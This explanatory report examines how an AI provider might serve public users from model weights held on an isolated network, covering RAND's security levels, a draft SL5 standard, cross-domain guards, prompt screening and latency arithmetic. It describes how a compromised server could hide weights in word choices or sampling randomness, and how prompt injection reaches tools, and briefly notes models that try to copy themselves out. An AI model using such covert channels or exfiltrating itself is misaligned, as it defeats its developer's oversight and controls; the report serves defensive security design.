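# Serving public AI users from model weights kept on an isolated network

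## Why serving users conflicts with isolating the weights

Model weights are the numbers that a developer's computers adjust while training an AI model on large amounts of text and other data. After training, the numbers stay fixed and make up the model, so anyone who has a copy and knows how to combine them can run the model without its developer. Companies that build the most capable models sell access to them over the internet. They also want to protect the weights from thieves, and the surest protection against remote theft is to keep the weights on a network with no connection to any other. These aims conflict because a customer's question has to reach a machine that holds the weights, and the answer has to come back.

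Someone who steals a model's weights gains more than a customer who pays to use the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about four characters of English). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The developer also loses control. It can refuse a customer's request, keep a record of it or close the account, but it can do none of this to someone who runs a private copy, and no one can recall that copy. Thiergart (2025) added in *Security*, a conference talk, that thieves can remove the safety training a developer put in before release.

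### The path of a request

An app sends the user's prompt over the internet to the gateway, the provider's machine on the users' side. The gateway checks the account, counts usage for billing and forwards the prompt to an inference server, a machine (or, for a large model, a group of machines) that holds the weights in its chips' memory. Software on the server splits the prompt into tokens. The chips run these through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights at each step, and compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds. The server can send each token back through the gateway as soon as it is generated, which is why chat products show their answers a few words at a time.

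Encryption protects the weights on a disk or a cable, but not throughout this loop. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written jointly with the security firm Irregular, points out that the calculation requires direct access to the values of the weights. The weights therefore have to exist in usable form in the same place that produces every word sent to users.

Security engineers would put the gateway and the inference server in separate security domains. A security domain is a network whose machines and users fall under one security policy, and an enclave is a small, isolated domain with especially strict rules. An organisation can install a cross-domain guard between two domains, a device that inspects each message and passes on only what its rules allow. Another option is a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light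 source at one end and only a sensor at the other.

A strict air gap means no network connection at all. People can still carry data across it on disks, so a company could serve customers willing to wait overnight, taking a day's prompts in by hand and bringing the answers out the next morning. It could not run an interactive service, because users expect the first words within seconds, and any equipment that moves prompts in and answers out that fast is a network connection. A single data diode, which passes data in only one direction, would block either the prompts or the answers. Two diodes, one in each direction, would let both through and so end the air gap. A provider that wants live users can therefore have, at best, a narrow, closely controlled connection, and its security depends on how much data an attacker could send through it.

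### The attacker inside and the receiver outside

The most important threat here is an attacker who already controls the inference server. Supply-chain tampering, bribed staff and prompts that trick the software around a model into running an attacker's code can all lead to this, and all are among the 38 routes to stolen weights that RAND lists. Once in control, the attacker can read every weight, because the server has to read them to run the model. The hard part is getting them out. If the server has no other connection, the answers to users are the only digital way out.

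An attacker can smuggle the weights out by altering the answers. Suppose that "big" and "large" would serve equally well at some point in a sentence. Malicious code on the server writes "big" if the next bit of the weights is a 0 and "large" if it is a 1. The customer still gets a good answer, and a guard that checks the format of the message finds nothing wrong. This is a covert channel, a way of sending information through something not meant to carry it. The receiver, the attacker's partner outside the network, knows the encoding, collects the answers, reads off the bits and reassembles the file. In a public service, the receiver can be an ordinary paying customer or someone with thousands of accounts under different names. The receiver can also collect bits from answers that other people post online.

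Confidential computing helps prevent a server from being compromised by keeping the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, which runs only code that the owner has signed. RAND recommends it for the upper security levels, provided that the signed code returns only the model's response. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaps in current products. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the neighbouring general-purpose processor, and vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. The standard is designed for an adversary comparable to 1,000 specialists who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and are years ahead of public knowledge. It would be rash to rely on the server staying uncompromised against such an adversary. The standard also counts models that try to copy themselves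 out as a form of insider threat, although its first draft has no measures specific to them.

A user who only sends prompts, with no accomplice inside, has a much harder time stealing the weights. The server returns only the model's genuine answers, which may reveal enough to train an imitation but do not amount to a copy of the file. Someone who carries off the disks or chips does not need answers at all, so a limit on outgoing text does nothing to stop them, though locks, armed guards and tamper-resistant casings might. RAND warns that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, so a provider that closed the covert channel completely would still be exposed to imitation and physical theft.

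### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts protection into five levels according to the attackers a system should withstand, and each level includes the measures of those below it. The rules at lower levels mostly restrict which employees can access the weights, while those at higher levels increasingly restrict what the machines can send out.

| Level | Attackers a system should withstand | What RAND asks of access to the weights |
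|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only the relevant groups of employees have access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | The weights stay on servers, and staff log in with hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Even authorised staff work through interfaces that make copying hard; a public service could accept only text and return only tokens or their scores |
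| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state services | Every outside connection runs through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code; hardware also limits the output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | The weights sit on a completely isolated network, or inside tamperproof modules that cannot output them |

Of the two options at SL5, RAND expected the isolated network to be used for training and much of research. It expected the modules to be used for production, including a public API (the interface through which customers' programs send requests). These modules are based on the hardware security module, a sealed device that holds a secret key and performs operations with it on request without releasing the key. Organizations that vouch for the identity of websites guard their most important keys in a similar way.

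RAND acknowledged that the analogy has limits. A key is a tiny file, whereas a frontier model needs many chips that exchange data at high speed, and RAND knew of no existing device of this kind for AI. It also left open how to stop the weights from leaking through inference results, the covert channel described above. In 2024, RAND concluded that no organisation could yet achieve SL5 and that supporting production models at that level needed more research and development.

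Progress since then has been hard to see from outside. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. Her list of open problems in the same talk included whether inference could continue at SL5 at all.

### What the draft SL5 standard leaves out

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group that wants American AI companies to have the option of SL5 protection within a few years. The Institute for Security and Technology hosts the project and acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of SL5. The group's main product so far is the standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026), written as additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency.

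The architecture has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, may span several sites but is air-gapped from everything else. It contains the Weight Enclaves, which are isolated subnetworks for systems that need direct access to the weights of a "covered" model, one the company has designated for SL5 protection. These include inference and training systems.

A company that follows the draft as written cannot offer a covered model to the public. The draft requires inference on such a model to take place in a Weight Enclave, and it prohibits external network connections. One NIST control tells organisations to put publicly accessible components on separate subnetworks and to choose between physical and logical separation. Thiergart and colleagues enter "not applicable" for that choice because the SL5 Network "contains no publicly accessible system components". The company could still sell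 access to lower-risk models, which may run outside the enclaves.

Two other provisions also conflict with serving the public. One requires external data, which includes customers' prompts, to wait in a staging area until it passes screening. The other lists the outputs of covered models among the critical assets to be protected, since an adversary could use them to imitate or reverse-engineer the model, but a public service continually sends those outputs to strangers.

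The draft leaves this out because its primary use case is a laboratory close to fully automated AI research. At that stage, Thiergart and colleagues argue, a frontier model's economic value comes increasingly from the research it does for its owner, more than from serving customers. Their evidence is thin. They cite statements by OpenAI and by Anthropic's chief executive about when such automation might arrive, which don't establish whether a company could afford to give up its customers when it does. A laboratory that pays for its computers with customers' fees may well want to protect a model at this level and still sell access to it.

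RAND and the Task Force disagree about public access at SL5. RAND expected a public API, on hardware that nobody had built. Thiergart and colleagues ask for several of the same hardware features (tamper protection, signed code, memory that the host computer cannot read) but keep the service internal. They do allow API access across the boundary of a Weight Enclave, so that staff and AI systems elsewhere on the SL5 Network can query a covered model. Under the draft, model output therefore already leaves the enclave, but only for recipients on the SL5 Network, who would need a way across the air gap to get it outside. Anyone with a credit card could receive output from a public API.

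This does not show that public serving at SL5 is impossible. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, and its authors expect to refine it considerably. It was still at version 0.1 when last updated on 4 June 2026, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), part of a web copy of the text.

### The reference case

How dangerous a connection is depends on the size of the model and how much text crosses the connection. The reference case assumes weights of 1 TB (8×10^12 bits) and a service that generates 10^12 output tokens a day, enough for two billion answers of 500 tokens each. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and they don't describe any particular company. The model size has some support, since RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models were already 1 TB or larger. The daily output is an assumption about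 what a very large public service might produce.

Such a service sends out about 4 TB of plain text a day, assuming four characters per token and one byte per character. That is four times the size of the weights file, which has to stay on the isolated network. The draft SL5 standard relies on a hardware limit on outbound data as its last line of defence. Thiergart and colleagues state that this defence assumes the model is substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. In the reference case, a single day's answers already violate that assumption.

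## How a prompt and its answer cross a guard

Armed forces and intelligence agencies isolate their sensitive networks but still need to pass some messages in and out. They use cross-domain solutions, which are combinations of guards, data diodes and content filters that carry all the traffic between two networks. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a two-way solution should have physically separate paths in and out, and a common way to build one is a pair of diodes with filtering equipment around them. An AI company could put the same arrangement between its gateway and its inference servers.

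### One request, step by step

The user's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the prompt and checks the account. The gateway then removes whatever the model does not need, such as the user's name, internet address and browser details. Finally, it writes a plain record with fields for a request number, the text of the conversation so far, the name of the model and the maximum length of the answer.

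The record now has to cross a diode. An ordinary network connection cannot do this because, even when data moves in only one direction, the receiving computer sends back confirmations of what has arrived, and the diode blocks them. The connection therefore has to end on one side and a new one has to begin on the other, which engineers call a protocol break. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload*, a vendor's introduction to the subject, calls the two ends a "catcher" and a "thrower". The catcher communicates with the gateway normally, but passes on only the record. The thrower opens its own connection to the next machine inside. If a record is lost, no error message can come back through the diode, so the gateway has to try again if no answer arrives in time.

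The inbound guard checks each field of the record against a rule. The model's name must be on a list, the maximum length must be a whole number within a set range, and the text must contain only valid characters and stay within a fixed size. If every field passes, the guard writes a new record from the checked values and discards the original. The inference server receives the new record and generates an answer as usual.

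The answer leaves by the second path, through a second guard and a diode that points outwards. The outbound record can be even simpler, consisting of the request number, a piece of text, its sequence number and a marker on the last piece. Some products also require proof that the message was inspected. Isode, a software company, describes an Oakdoor export diode that checks a code attached to each message. An approved checking process on the inside computes the code from the message and a secret key, so a compromised inference server without the key could not skip the inspection by sending its text straight to the diode.

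Strict checking makes it hard to show users an answer a few words at a time. The SL5 draft builds on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which covers guards under AC-4, its control on the flow of information. Enhancement 31 of AC-4 requires that content which fails a check never reach the other side. To meet this requirement for a whole answer, a guard must hold the answer until the last word has arrived, which makes the user wait longer. If the guard releases the answer piece by piece, it can stop at the piece that fails, but the earlier pieces will already have crossed.

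When an answer reaches the gateway, the gateway looks up the request number in its table of open requests, finds the waiting connection, encrypts the text again and sends it to the user. A compromised server could also send pieces of the weights in extra records that answer no request. The gateway would normally discard these records, but it faces the internet, and an attacker who had broken into it could collect them. To protect the weights, the outbound guard therefore needs its own list of open requests, which the inbound guard can supply over another one-way link, and should pass at most one answer of limited length for each request. An attacker at the gateway could still invent requests, so the list does not limit the total volume of requests or answers.

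### What a guard does that a firewall does not

Like a guard, a firewall blocks unwanted traffic between networks. According to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), a firewall blocks some traffic between networks that are normally connected, while a cross-domain solution allows some traffic between networks that are normally separated. A firewall examines packets, the small units into which networks divide data, and forwards those its rules allow, so the packets that arrive inside are the ones the outsider made. Because of the protocol break, a guard forwards no packets and instead writes the message that arrives inside.

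NIST lists this rebuilding as enhancement 24 and rates it among the most effective ways to stop attacks and large classes of data theft. It is effective because common data formats let a program write the same data in many ways. In JSON, the usual format for requests to an AI service, a program may add spaces between elements, put the fields in any order and write the same letter in several ways. Each of these choices can carry hidden bits, and an unusual combination may also cause errors in a badly written program on the receiving side. A guard that always writes the record in one layout removes these choices.

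High-assurance guards also use several filters. Enhancement 27 requires the filters for each type of data to be independent, with different code and different supporting libraries. Two filters that share a library also share its bugs, so a message that gets past one would get past both. Enhancement 28 puts the filters in a single line, so every message has to go through each one. NIST warns that parallel arrangements create ways to bypass a filter or fail to invoke it.

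Finally, a guard fails closed, meaning that a message does not pass if a filter crashes or stops halfway. Enhancement 29 requires a separate component to confirm that every filter has finished without error and in the right order. Because of this rule, an attacker who discovers a prompt that crashes a filter can send it repeatedly and take a public service offline. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists this kind of disruption among the threats to a guard.

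In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the design requirements for guards that protect classified information, under a strategy called Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy covers all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information or that companies sell for export. A private company's model weights fall outside that scope, though the company could adopt the requirements voluntarily if it could obtain them. Adam lists version 4.1, dated July 2022, and refers readers to Intelink, a government network, for the text, so outsiders have to rely on vendors' accounts. According to one, Owl Cyber Defense's *New rules for sharing data with high threat networks*, the newer guidance shifts away from software and calls for hardware that enforces separation and filtering on one-way paths between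 classified and high-threat networks.

Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes an existing product of this type, the iX appliance, which has one circuit board for data going in and another for data coming out. Such equipment already handles request-and-response traffic. Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* advertises diodes for browsing down, in which staff on a sensitive network visit pages on a less sensitive one. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the UK's newest official guidance covers calls to outside services through APIs. In browsing down, however, a trusted person on the sensitive network starts each exchange, whereas a public AI service takes requests from strangers and answers them from the sensitive side.

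Adam estimates that a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars, and he recommends buying an existing one and giving it new rules where possible. A short text record is about as simple a format as a guard has to handle, so an existing product with new rules could plausibly do the checks. It is much less certain that existing products could carry the traffic of a large public service.

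### Attacks that arrive in a prompt

The Australian guidance warns, among other threats, that an outsider could send in malicious software to leak data out by the return path. This threat closely fits a public AI service. An attacker who managed it with a prompt would not need a bribed employee or a tampered chip to gain control of the inference server.

Before the model starts its calculation, ordinary software on the server unpacks the request, splits the text into tokens and reserves memory. A mistake in any of these programs may let a malformed request run the sender's code. For example, a record may list its text as 100 bytes long when it is actually 10,000. A program that doesn't check the length reserves space for 100 bytes and writes the rest over adjacent memory, possibly including the program's own instructions. A guard that rebuilds records stops this attack because it counts the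 characters itself and writes the correct length into the new record. The guard's parser then has to handle the malformed record, so designers keep the parser very small. They can even build it into a chip with fixed logic, which leaves an attacker no general-purpose computer to take over.

Rebuilding does not protect against a harmful prompt that is well formed. If a rare sequence of valid characters triggers a bug in the software that splits text into tokens, the guard copies that sequence into the new record. NIST suggests restricting text fields to letters and digits and prohibiting special characters. A military status report loses little under that restriction, but a public chat service has to accept computer code, mathematics and dozens of writing systems. Images and documents are harder still to check, because the programs that decode them are large and one file can contain others.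 The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that confidence in the checks falls as the data becomes more complex. A provider that accepted only text through the guard would avoid a large part of this risk but lose some customers.

Attackers can use text against the model as well as the software around it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page the user wants summarised. Neither gives the attacker the weights directly, because the model only produces tokens and cannot open the weights file. The danger comes from software that acts on those tokens. If the server lets the model run programs or read files, an attacker whose injection succeeds can do whatever those tools allow.

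Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding environments inside Weight Enclaves. When a model writes code for a research experiment, the code runs in a confined machine elsewhere on the SL5 Network. A public service could likewise run every tool on the users' side of the boundary. Each tool call would then cross the guard on its way out, and each result would come back in as new external data. A single task for a coding assistant might involve dozens of crossings.

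Prompts are also useful to an attacker who already controls the server. Whoever is receiving the stolen weights can put an agreed phrase into an innocent question to tell the malicious code which part to send next, or to ask again for a part that went missing. The inbound guard has no basis for blocking such a phrase.

### Screening prompts while the user waits

The SL5 draft classes jailbreaks and similar inputs as malicious code. It requires the staging area for external data to be physically separate from internal systems. Automated screening there must cover everything a model might take as input, including prompts, images and audio. Anything that fails goes into quarantine for human review.

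Automated detection can work for an interactive service. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise attacks, can run in the staging area and pass most prompts on with some added delay. Human review is harder to fit into a live service, and the draft is inconsistent about how much the company needs. In their summary of key measures, Thiergart and colleagues keep external data in staging until it "completes automated detection and human review", which, read literally, means every prompt. The detailed controls require human review only for quarantined data, and the company may review all of it or a sample large enough to validate the detectors.

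In the reference case, this choice determines whether the rule is workable. Two billion answers a day mean two billion prompts, and a reviewer who spends one minute on each can check 480 in an eight-hour day.

| Share of prompts that people review | Prompts to review per day | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 billion | about 4.2 million |
| 1% | 20 million | about 42,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 million | about 4,200 |
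| 0.01% | 200,000 | about 420 |

A large company could employ the few hundred people in the last row, and perhaps the few thousand in the row above. But the minute of reading alone is too long for a chat user to wait, and any queue would add to it.

The provider can refuse flagged prompts immediately so that users don't have to wait for human review. The user gets an error message, the prompt stays in quarantine, and reviewers later read a sample to find out how well the screen works. This nearly satisfies the detailed controls. It falls short because they call for human review before the company clears or rejects quarantined data, and leaving a prompt in quarantine permanently amounts to rejecting it. But the rule is meant to keep hostile data out, and an immediate refusal does that at least as well. The drawback is that customers also get an error message when the screen flags a harmless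 prompt by mistake.

The screen will also miss attacks, which is a bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues concede that robust detection "remains an open research problem" and that the best measures available "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require companies to invest in detection research but say it may not produce the necessary breakthroughs. Detection is harder for a public service than inside a laboratory, because anyone can open an account and try variations until one gets through.

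Suppose a provider receives two billion prompts a day, of which one in a million is a real attack, and its screen catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. Each day the screen would quarantine 1,800 attacks along with about two million harmless prompts, and 200 attacks would reach the model. These figures are invented, but even one success may be enough for the kind of adversary the draft describes. A provider should still screen prompts, because screening stops simple attacks and yields samples to study. But it should not count on screening to keep the server uncompromised, and should rely on limits on what leaves the server to protect the weights.

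### Why the guard cannot judge the wording

Guards work best on messages in which every field has a short list of permitted values. The Australian guidance lists transferring fixed-format messages between government and military systems as a typical use, and NIST's enhancement 14 calls for fully enumerated formats of this kind. An answer in ordinary language cannot meet that requirement. NIST classes written language, along with pictures and sound, as unstructured data because its structure gives a filter's designer little basis for rules about how sensitive the content is.

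A guard can still tidy the form of free text. Unicode, the standard character set for digital text, contains invisible characters and letters from different alphabets that look identical. A compromised server could hide one bit in every "a" by switching between the Latin and Cyrillic letters. The guard can remove invisible characters, reject words that mix alphabets and reduce runs of spaces to a standard length. It can also block long strings of random-looking characters. NIST's enhancement 4, on encrypted information, extends to encoded data that the filters do not recognise, so a strict reading would require this block. It would affect programmers, because code often contains checksums, keys and encoded images.

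None of this affects the choice of words. An honest server uses random numbers to pick its tokens. Malicious code can replace those numbers with encrypted bits of the weights, which also look random. If the code still follows the model's probabilities, its answers have the same statistical properties as honest ones. Neither a filter for forbidden words nor a careful human reader would find anything, since an honest server might have chosen the same words. The data is hidden in which of many acceptable answers the server produced. Detecting it requires repeating the calculation with the random numbers the server should have used, which a guard cannot do without a copy of the model.

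The Australian Cyber Security Centre also concludes, about guards in general, that a solution which handles complex data can reduce the capacity of a covert channel but is unlikely to eliminate the channel. It calls the methods for hiding data among valid data "effectively unlimited".

### What the guard has to read, and users' privacy

All of these checks need readable text. Enhancement 4 requires organisations to keep encrypted information from bypassing them, for instance by decrypting or blocking it. The rule matters most for outbound traffic, because well-encrypted answers and encrypted weights both look like random data. If answers left the enclave encrypted, a compromised server could send weights instead, and the outbound guard could not detect the substitution.

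This rules out the strongest privacy that a provider could offer. The user's device would encrypt the prompt so that only the AI chip could decrypt it, and the chip would encrypt the answer before anything else could read it, so the provider's staff would see neither. Thiergart and colleagues similarly ask that data arrive encrypted from its origin and that only the AI chip decrypt it, mainly to protect the model from a compromised host computer. Their draft also requires prompts to be screened. A company can meet both requirements only if it screens prompts before the final encryption, on a machine that can read them.

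A middle course is to end the user's encryption at the guards, so that the gateway handles only ciphertext. The user's app would encrypt each prompt with the inbound guard's public key and enclose a one-time key for the answer. The inbound guard would decrypt the prompt, check it and pass the one-time key directly to the outbound guard, which would check the answer and then encrypt it. An intruder at the gateway could then read neither prompts nor answers, and the inference server would have no influence over the encryption. But the guards would have to run cryptographic software on data from strangers, which adds complexity to the devices that most need to be simple. The provider would still have to persuade users that the guards keep no copies.

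In an ordinary AI service, the provider's machines already process prompts in readable form, so the guard mainly adds records and more readers. NIST's enhancement 26 requires a record of what the filters did with each message. The provider can meet this requirement by recording the request number, the message's size and the result of each check, and deleting the text. The SL5 draft goes further by having companies keep samples of the hostile content they detect and track which version of the detector screened which data, so that they can scan the data again when detectors improve. To do this for a public service, the provider would have to store prompts that passed the first scan.

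Human review is the most intrusive part, because many flagged prompts will be harmless and some will contain medical histories, contracts or private messages. The gateway can remove the account name before a prompt reaches a reviewer, but it cannot reliably remove what users write about themselves. A hospital or a law firm may not be allowed to use a service on those terms. The provider could offer to delete such customers' flagged prompts immediately, but it would then learn less about attacks made through their accounts.

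## Latency and volume at the scale of a public service

Large providers publish how many tokens their models process, which gives a rough idea of the traffic a guard would face. The figures below cover only their APIs and come from OpenAI (2025), a later OpenAI announcement, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026).

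| Date | Provider | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | 6 billion | 8.6 trillion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | over 15 billion | over 21.6 trillion |
| July 2026 | Google | about 22 billion | about 32 trillion |
| October 2026 | Google | nearly 32 billion | about 46 trillion |

Google's API total more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026. By May 2026, the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 107 trillion a day, across all its products, including search, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web (*Google pokazał swoją potęgę*, 2026).

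These totals combine the tokens that models read with the tokens they write, and the providers do not publish separate figures. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* also objects that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of how much people use the service. An older figure, quoted in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*, covers output alone. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 133 billion tokens. The reference case of 10^12 output tokens a day is 7.5 times as large.

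For current services, output has to be estimated from the ratio of input to output. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, read far more than they write. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a production service where the median request carried 50,000 to 100,000 input tokens and produced 200 to 500 output tokens. If Google's API read 150 tokens for every token it wrote, its output in October 2026 would have been about 0.3 trillion tokens a day. At a ratio of ten to one, it would have been about 4.2 trillion. The reference case lies between these estimates, at a ratio of about 45 to one.

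The reference case is therefore a plausible load for one of the largest services, though a heavy one for a single model, since Google's total covers several. By comparison, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from more than 60 providers, at just over 1 trillion tokens a day, input and output combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that inference providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. The reference case sends out 4 TB of text. Some of that text might not need to cross the boundary, because many models write long intermediate reasoning that counts as output but can stay inside.

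### Bandwidth and message rate

The reference service generates about 11.6 million tokens a second on average. At four bytes each, that is about 370 Mbit/s, less than half the capacity of an ordinary office network cable.

The load on the guard grows when the server sends text in small pieces, because each record that crosses it needs a request number, a sequence number, a code to detect tampering and the usual network headers. If these take up 246 bytes, a record with a single four-byte token is 250 bytes long.

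| What each record contains | Records per second | Bandwidth | Time per record if one guard checked them one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 11.6 million | 23 Gbit/s | 0.09 microseconds |
| A block of 20 tokens | 579,000 | 1.5 Gbit/s | 1.7 microseconds |
| A whole answer of 500 tokens | 23,000 | 0.42 Gbit/s | 43 microseconds |

Even 23 Gbit/s is modest for a data centre, where single links of 100 Gbit/s are common. The time available for each record is the harder constraint. A processor needs roughly 0.1 microseconds to fetch one item from its main memory, so a guard that handled tokens one by one would run out of time looking up the request number, before it could check the characters and write a new record.

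A provider can solve this by running many guards in parallel. If one guard could check 10,000 short records a second, the average load would take three guards for whole answers, 58 for blocks of 20 tokens and about 1,160 for single tokens. These numbers double if traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, and the provider also needs spares. NIST's warning against parallel filters does not rule out this arrangement, provided that every guard contains the full series of filters and no record can skip one. But every additional guard needs the same rules and updates, and an attacker who controls the inference servers can look for a misconfigured one. Sending 20 tokens at a time instead of one is an easy way to keep the number of guards manageable.

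The assumed 10,000 records a second is only an example, and buyers should be careful with vendors' speed ratings. A guard that passes 1 MB files at 10 Gbit/s checks only 1,250 files a second. Sending whole answers in the reference case takes less than a twentieth of that bandwidth but requires more than 18 times as many checks. A useful rating would give records per second at the size the service will use, with all the filters switched on. Owl Cyber Defense's *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Data*, a marketing page for guards in military AI systems, claims high assurance even in "bandwidth-limited" environments but gives neither a message rate nor a delay. Guards built for field units on poor radio links may work very well there and still not suit a public chat service.

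Existing guides to isolated inference also don't establish whether it can handle the volume of a public service with acceptable latency. *AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments* (damocelj, 2026), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, explains how to run a small open model in a cluster that cannot open connections to the internet. Users reach the model through an encrypted link into the private network or from a machine already inside it. This setup may suit a bank's own staff, but it doesn't include a guard or handle traffic from the public.

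### Open sessions and lost records

At 50 tokens a second per user, the reference service has about 231,000 answers in progress at any moment. If each request stays open for a little under 11 seconds, the outbound guard's list of open requests holds about 250,000 entries. That is a small table for an ordinary computer, but it takes up scarce space on a minimal chip with fixed logic.

The guard needs more memory if it inspects text across several records. A server that sends one token at a time can split a forbidden string into pieces that each look harmless, so the guard has to store the recent text of every stream and check each new token against it. Storing the last 1,000 characters of a quarter of a million streams takes about 250 MB. All the records of one answer also have to go through the same guard, unless the guards share their stored text, which would make them more complicated.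 With 100 guards, each would handle about 2,300 answers, and if one failed closed, those answers would stop partway. The gateway could then resubmit the prompts through another guard.

Small records also make transmission errors more common. Because no confirmation can come back through the diode, the gateway has to detect the gap in the sequence numbers and send a new request for the missing text. If one record in a million were lost, the service would lose a million records a day when sending single tokens, 50,000 when sending blocks of 20 and 2,000 when sending whole answers. The service could make losses rare by sending everything twice. Doubling 0.42 Gbit/s adds little traffic, but doubling the single-token traffic adds another 23 Gbit/s and doubles the number of records to check.

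The provider also has to plan for growth, since by Adam's estimate a new cross-domain solution takes at least two years to build. If a service's traffic quadruples every year, as that of Google's API did in the year to October 2026, a guard sized for today's load will need to handle 16 times as much after two years. Being able to add identical units therefore matters more than the speed of any single unit.

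### A latency budget

Users of an ordinary chat service already wait before they see any output. Their request has to reach the data centre and be assigned to a free machine. The model then has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything, a stage called prefill, so long prompts lengthen the time to first token. The chips process the prompt's tokens in parallel, and Rinberg and colleagues describe prefill as typically three to ten times faster per token than generating the answer.

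The budget below assumes that an ordinary service takes half a second to deliver its first token and then generates 50 tokens a second. It allows 0.1 seconds for the inbound screen and guard and 0.05 seconds for the outbound guard. These delays are assumed, not measured on a product.

| Source of delay | One token at a time | Blocks of 20 tokens | Whole answer of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wait for the first token | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
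| Inbound screen and guard | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Filling the record | none | 0.4 s | 10 s |
| Outbound guard | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Time until the user sees text | 0.65 s | 1.05 s | 10.65 s |

With blocks of 20 tokens, the boundary about doubles the wait, and most of the added time is spent filling the block. If the outbound guard took a full second to check each block, the first words would arrive about a second later, but the rest would still follow at 50 tokens a second because the guard can check several blocks at once. Uneven delays are more annoying because they make the text stop and start. The gateway can hide them by keeping a small reserve of text and displaying it at a steady pace.

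Faster generation shortens the largest part of the latency budget. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its Ultrafast service tier, which generates up to 300 tokens a second in its coding product, according to *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At that speed, a block of 20 tokens takes less than 0.07 seconds and a 500-token answer takes about 1.7 seconds. The user of a whole-answer service would wait about 2.3 seconds instead of nearly 11, and the reference service would have only about 39,000 answers in progress at once. But the listed price for GPT-6 Astra on this tier is $300 per million output tokens for shorter contexts, or 15 cents for a 500-token answer, which is too much for most free services.

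### Chat, voice, agents and overnight jobs

In a text chat, sending tokens in blocks of 20 causes the user little delay after the initial wait. A block contains about 15 words, which take nearly four seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The model produces the next block in 0.4 seconds, so the text stays well ahead of the reader. Sending single tokens makes the display smoother but requires 20 times as many records. The gateway can imitate the smoother display by revealing each block word by word.

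A server could also end each block at the end of a sentence. The guard's filters would then receive complete sentences and have fewer strings to reassemble, although the varying block lengths could carry hidden data. Holding back the whole answer until the guard has checked it adds a second for a 50-token reply, but could add a minute for a long essay.

Users of voice assistants tolerate less delay, because people in conversation usually respond to each other within a fraction of a second. After the first words, the model can easily keep up, since speech at 150 words a minute uses about 3.3 tokens a second and the model generates 50. The server can therefore send a short first block of five tokens, which takes 0.1 seconds to fill, and longer blocks afterwards. Those five tokens take about 1.5 seconds to say, and by then the model has generated 75 more. With the delays in the budget, the assistant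 would have its first words after 0.75 seconds, plus the time needed to recognise the user's speech and produce its own. Users would notice this delay but could still hold a conversation.

In a chat, the provider can treat each request as a single, self-contained calculation. Coding agents work differently. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes how an agent turns one request into a loop. The model decides on an action, a program carries it out in a confined environment, and the result goes back to the model for the next decision. If the tools run on the users' side of the boundary, every turn of the loop crosses the guards in both directions.

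For *TraceLab* (2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded their own daily use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The roughly 4,300 sessions averaged 81 model steps and 100 tool calls each. A guard delay of 0.15 seconds per step would add 12 seconds to an 81-step session, while guards that took a second in each direction would add 2.7 minutes. For comparison, if each step produced 350 tokens at 50 a second, the model would spend about nine and a half minutes writing, and the tools would need additional time. A programmer might barely notice the faster guards but would probably object to the slower ones.

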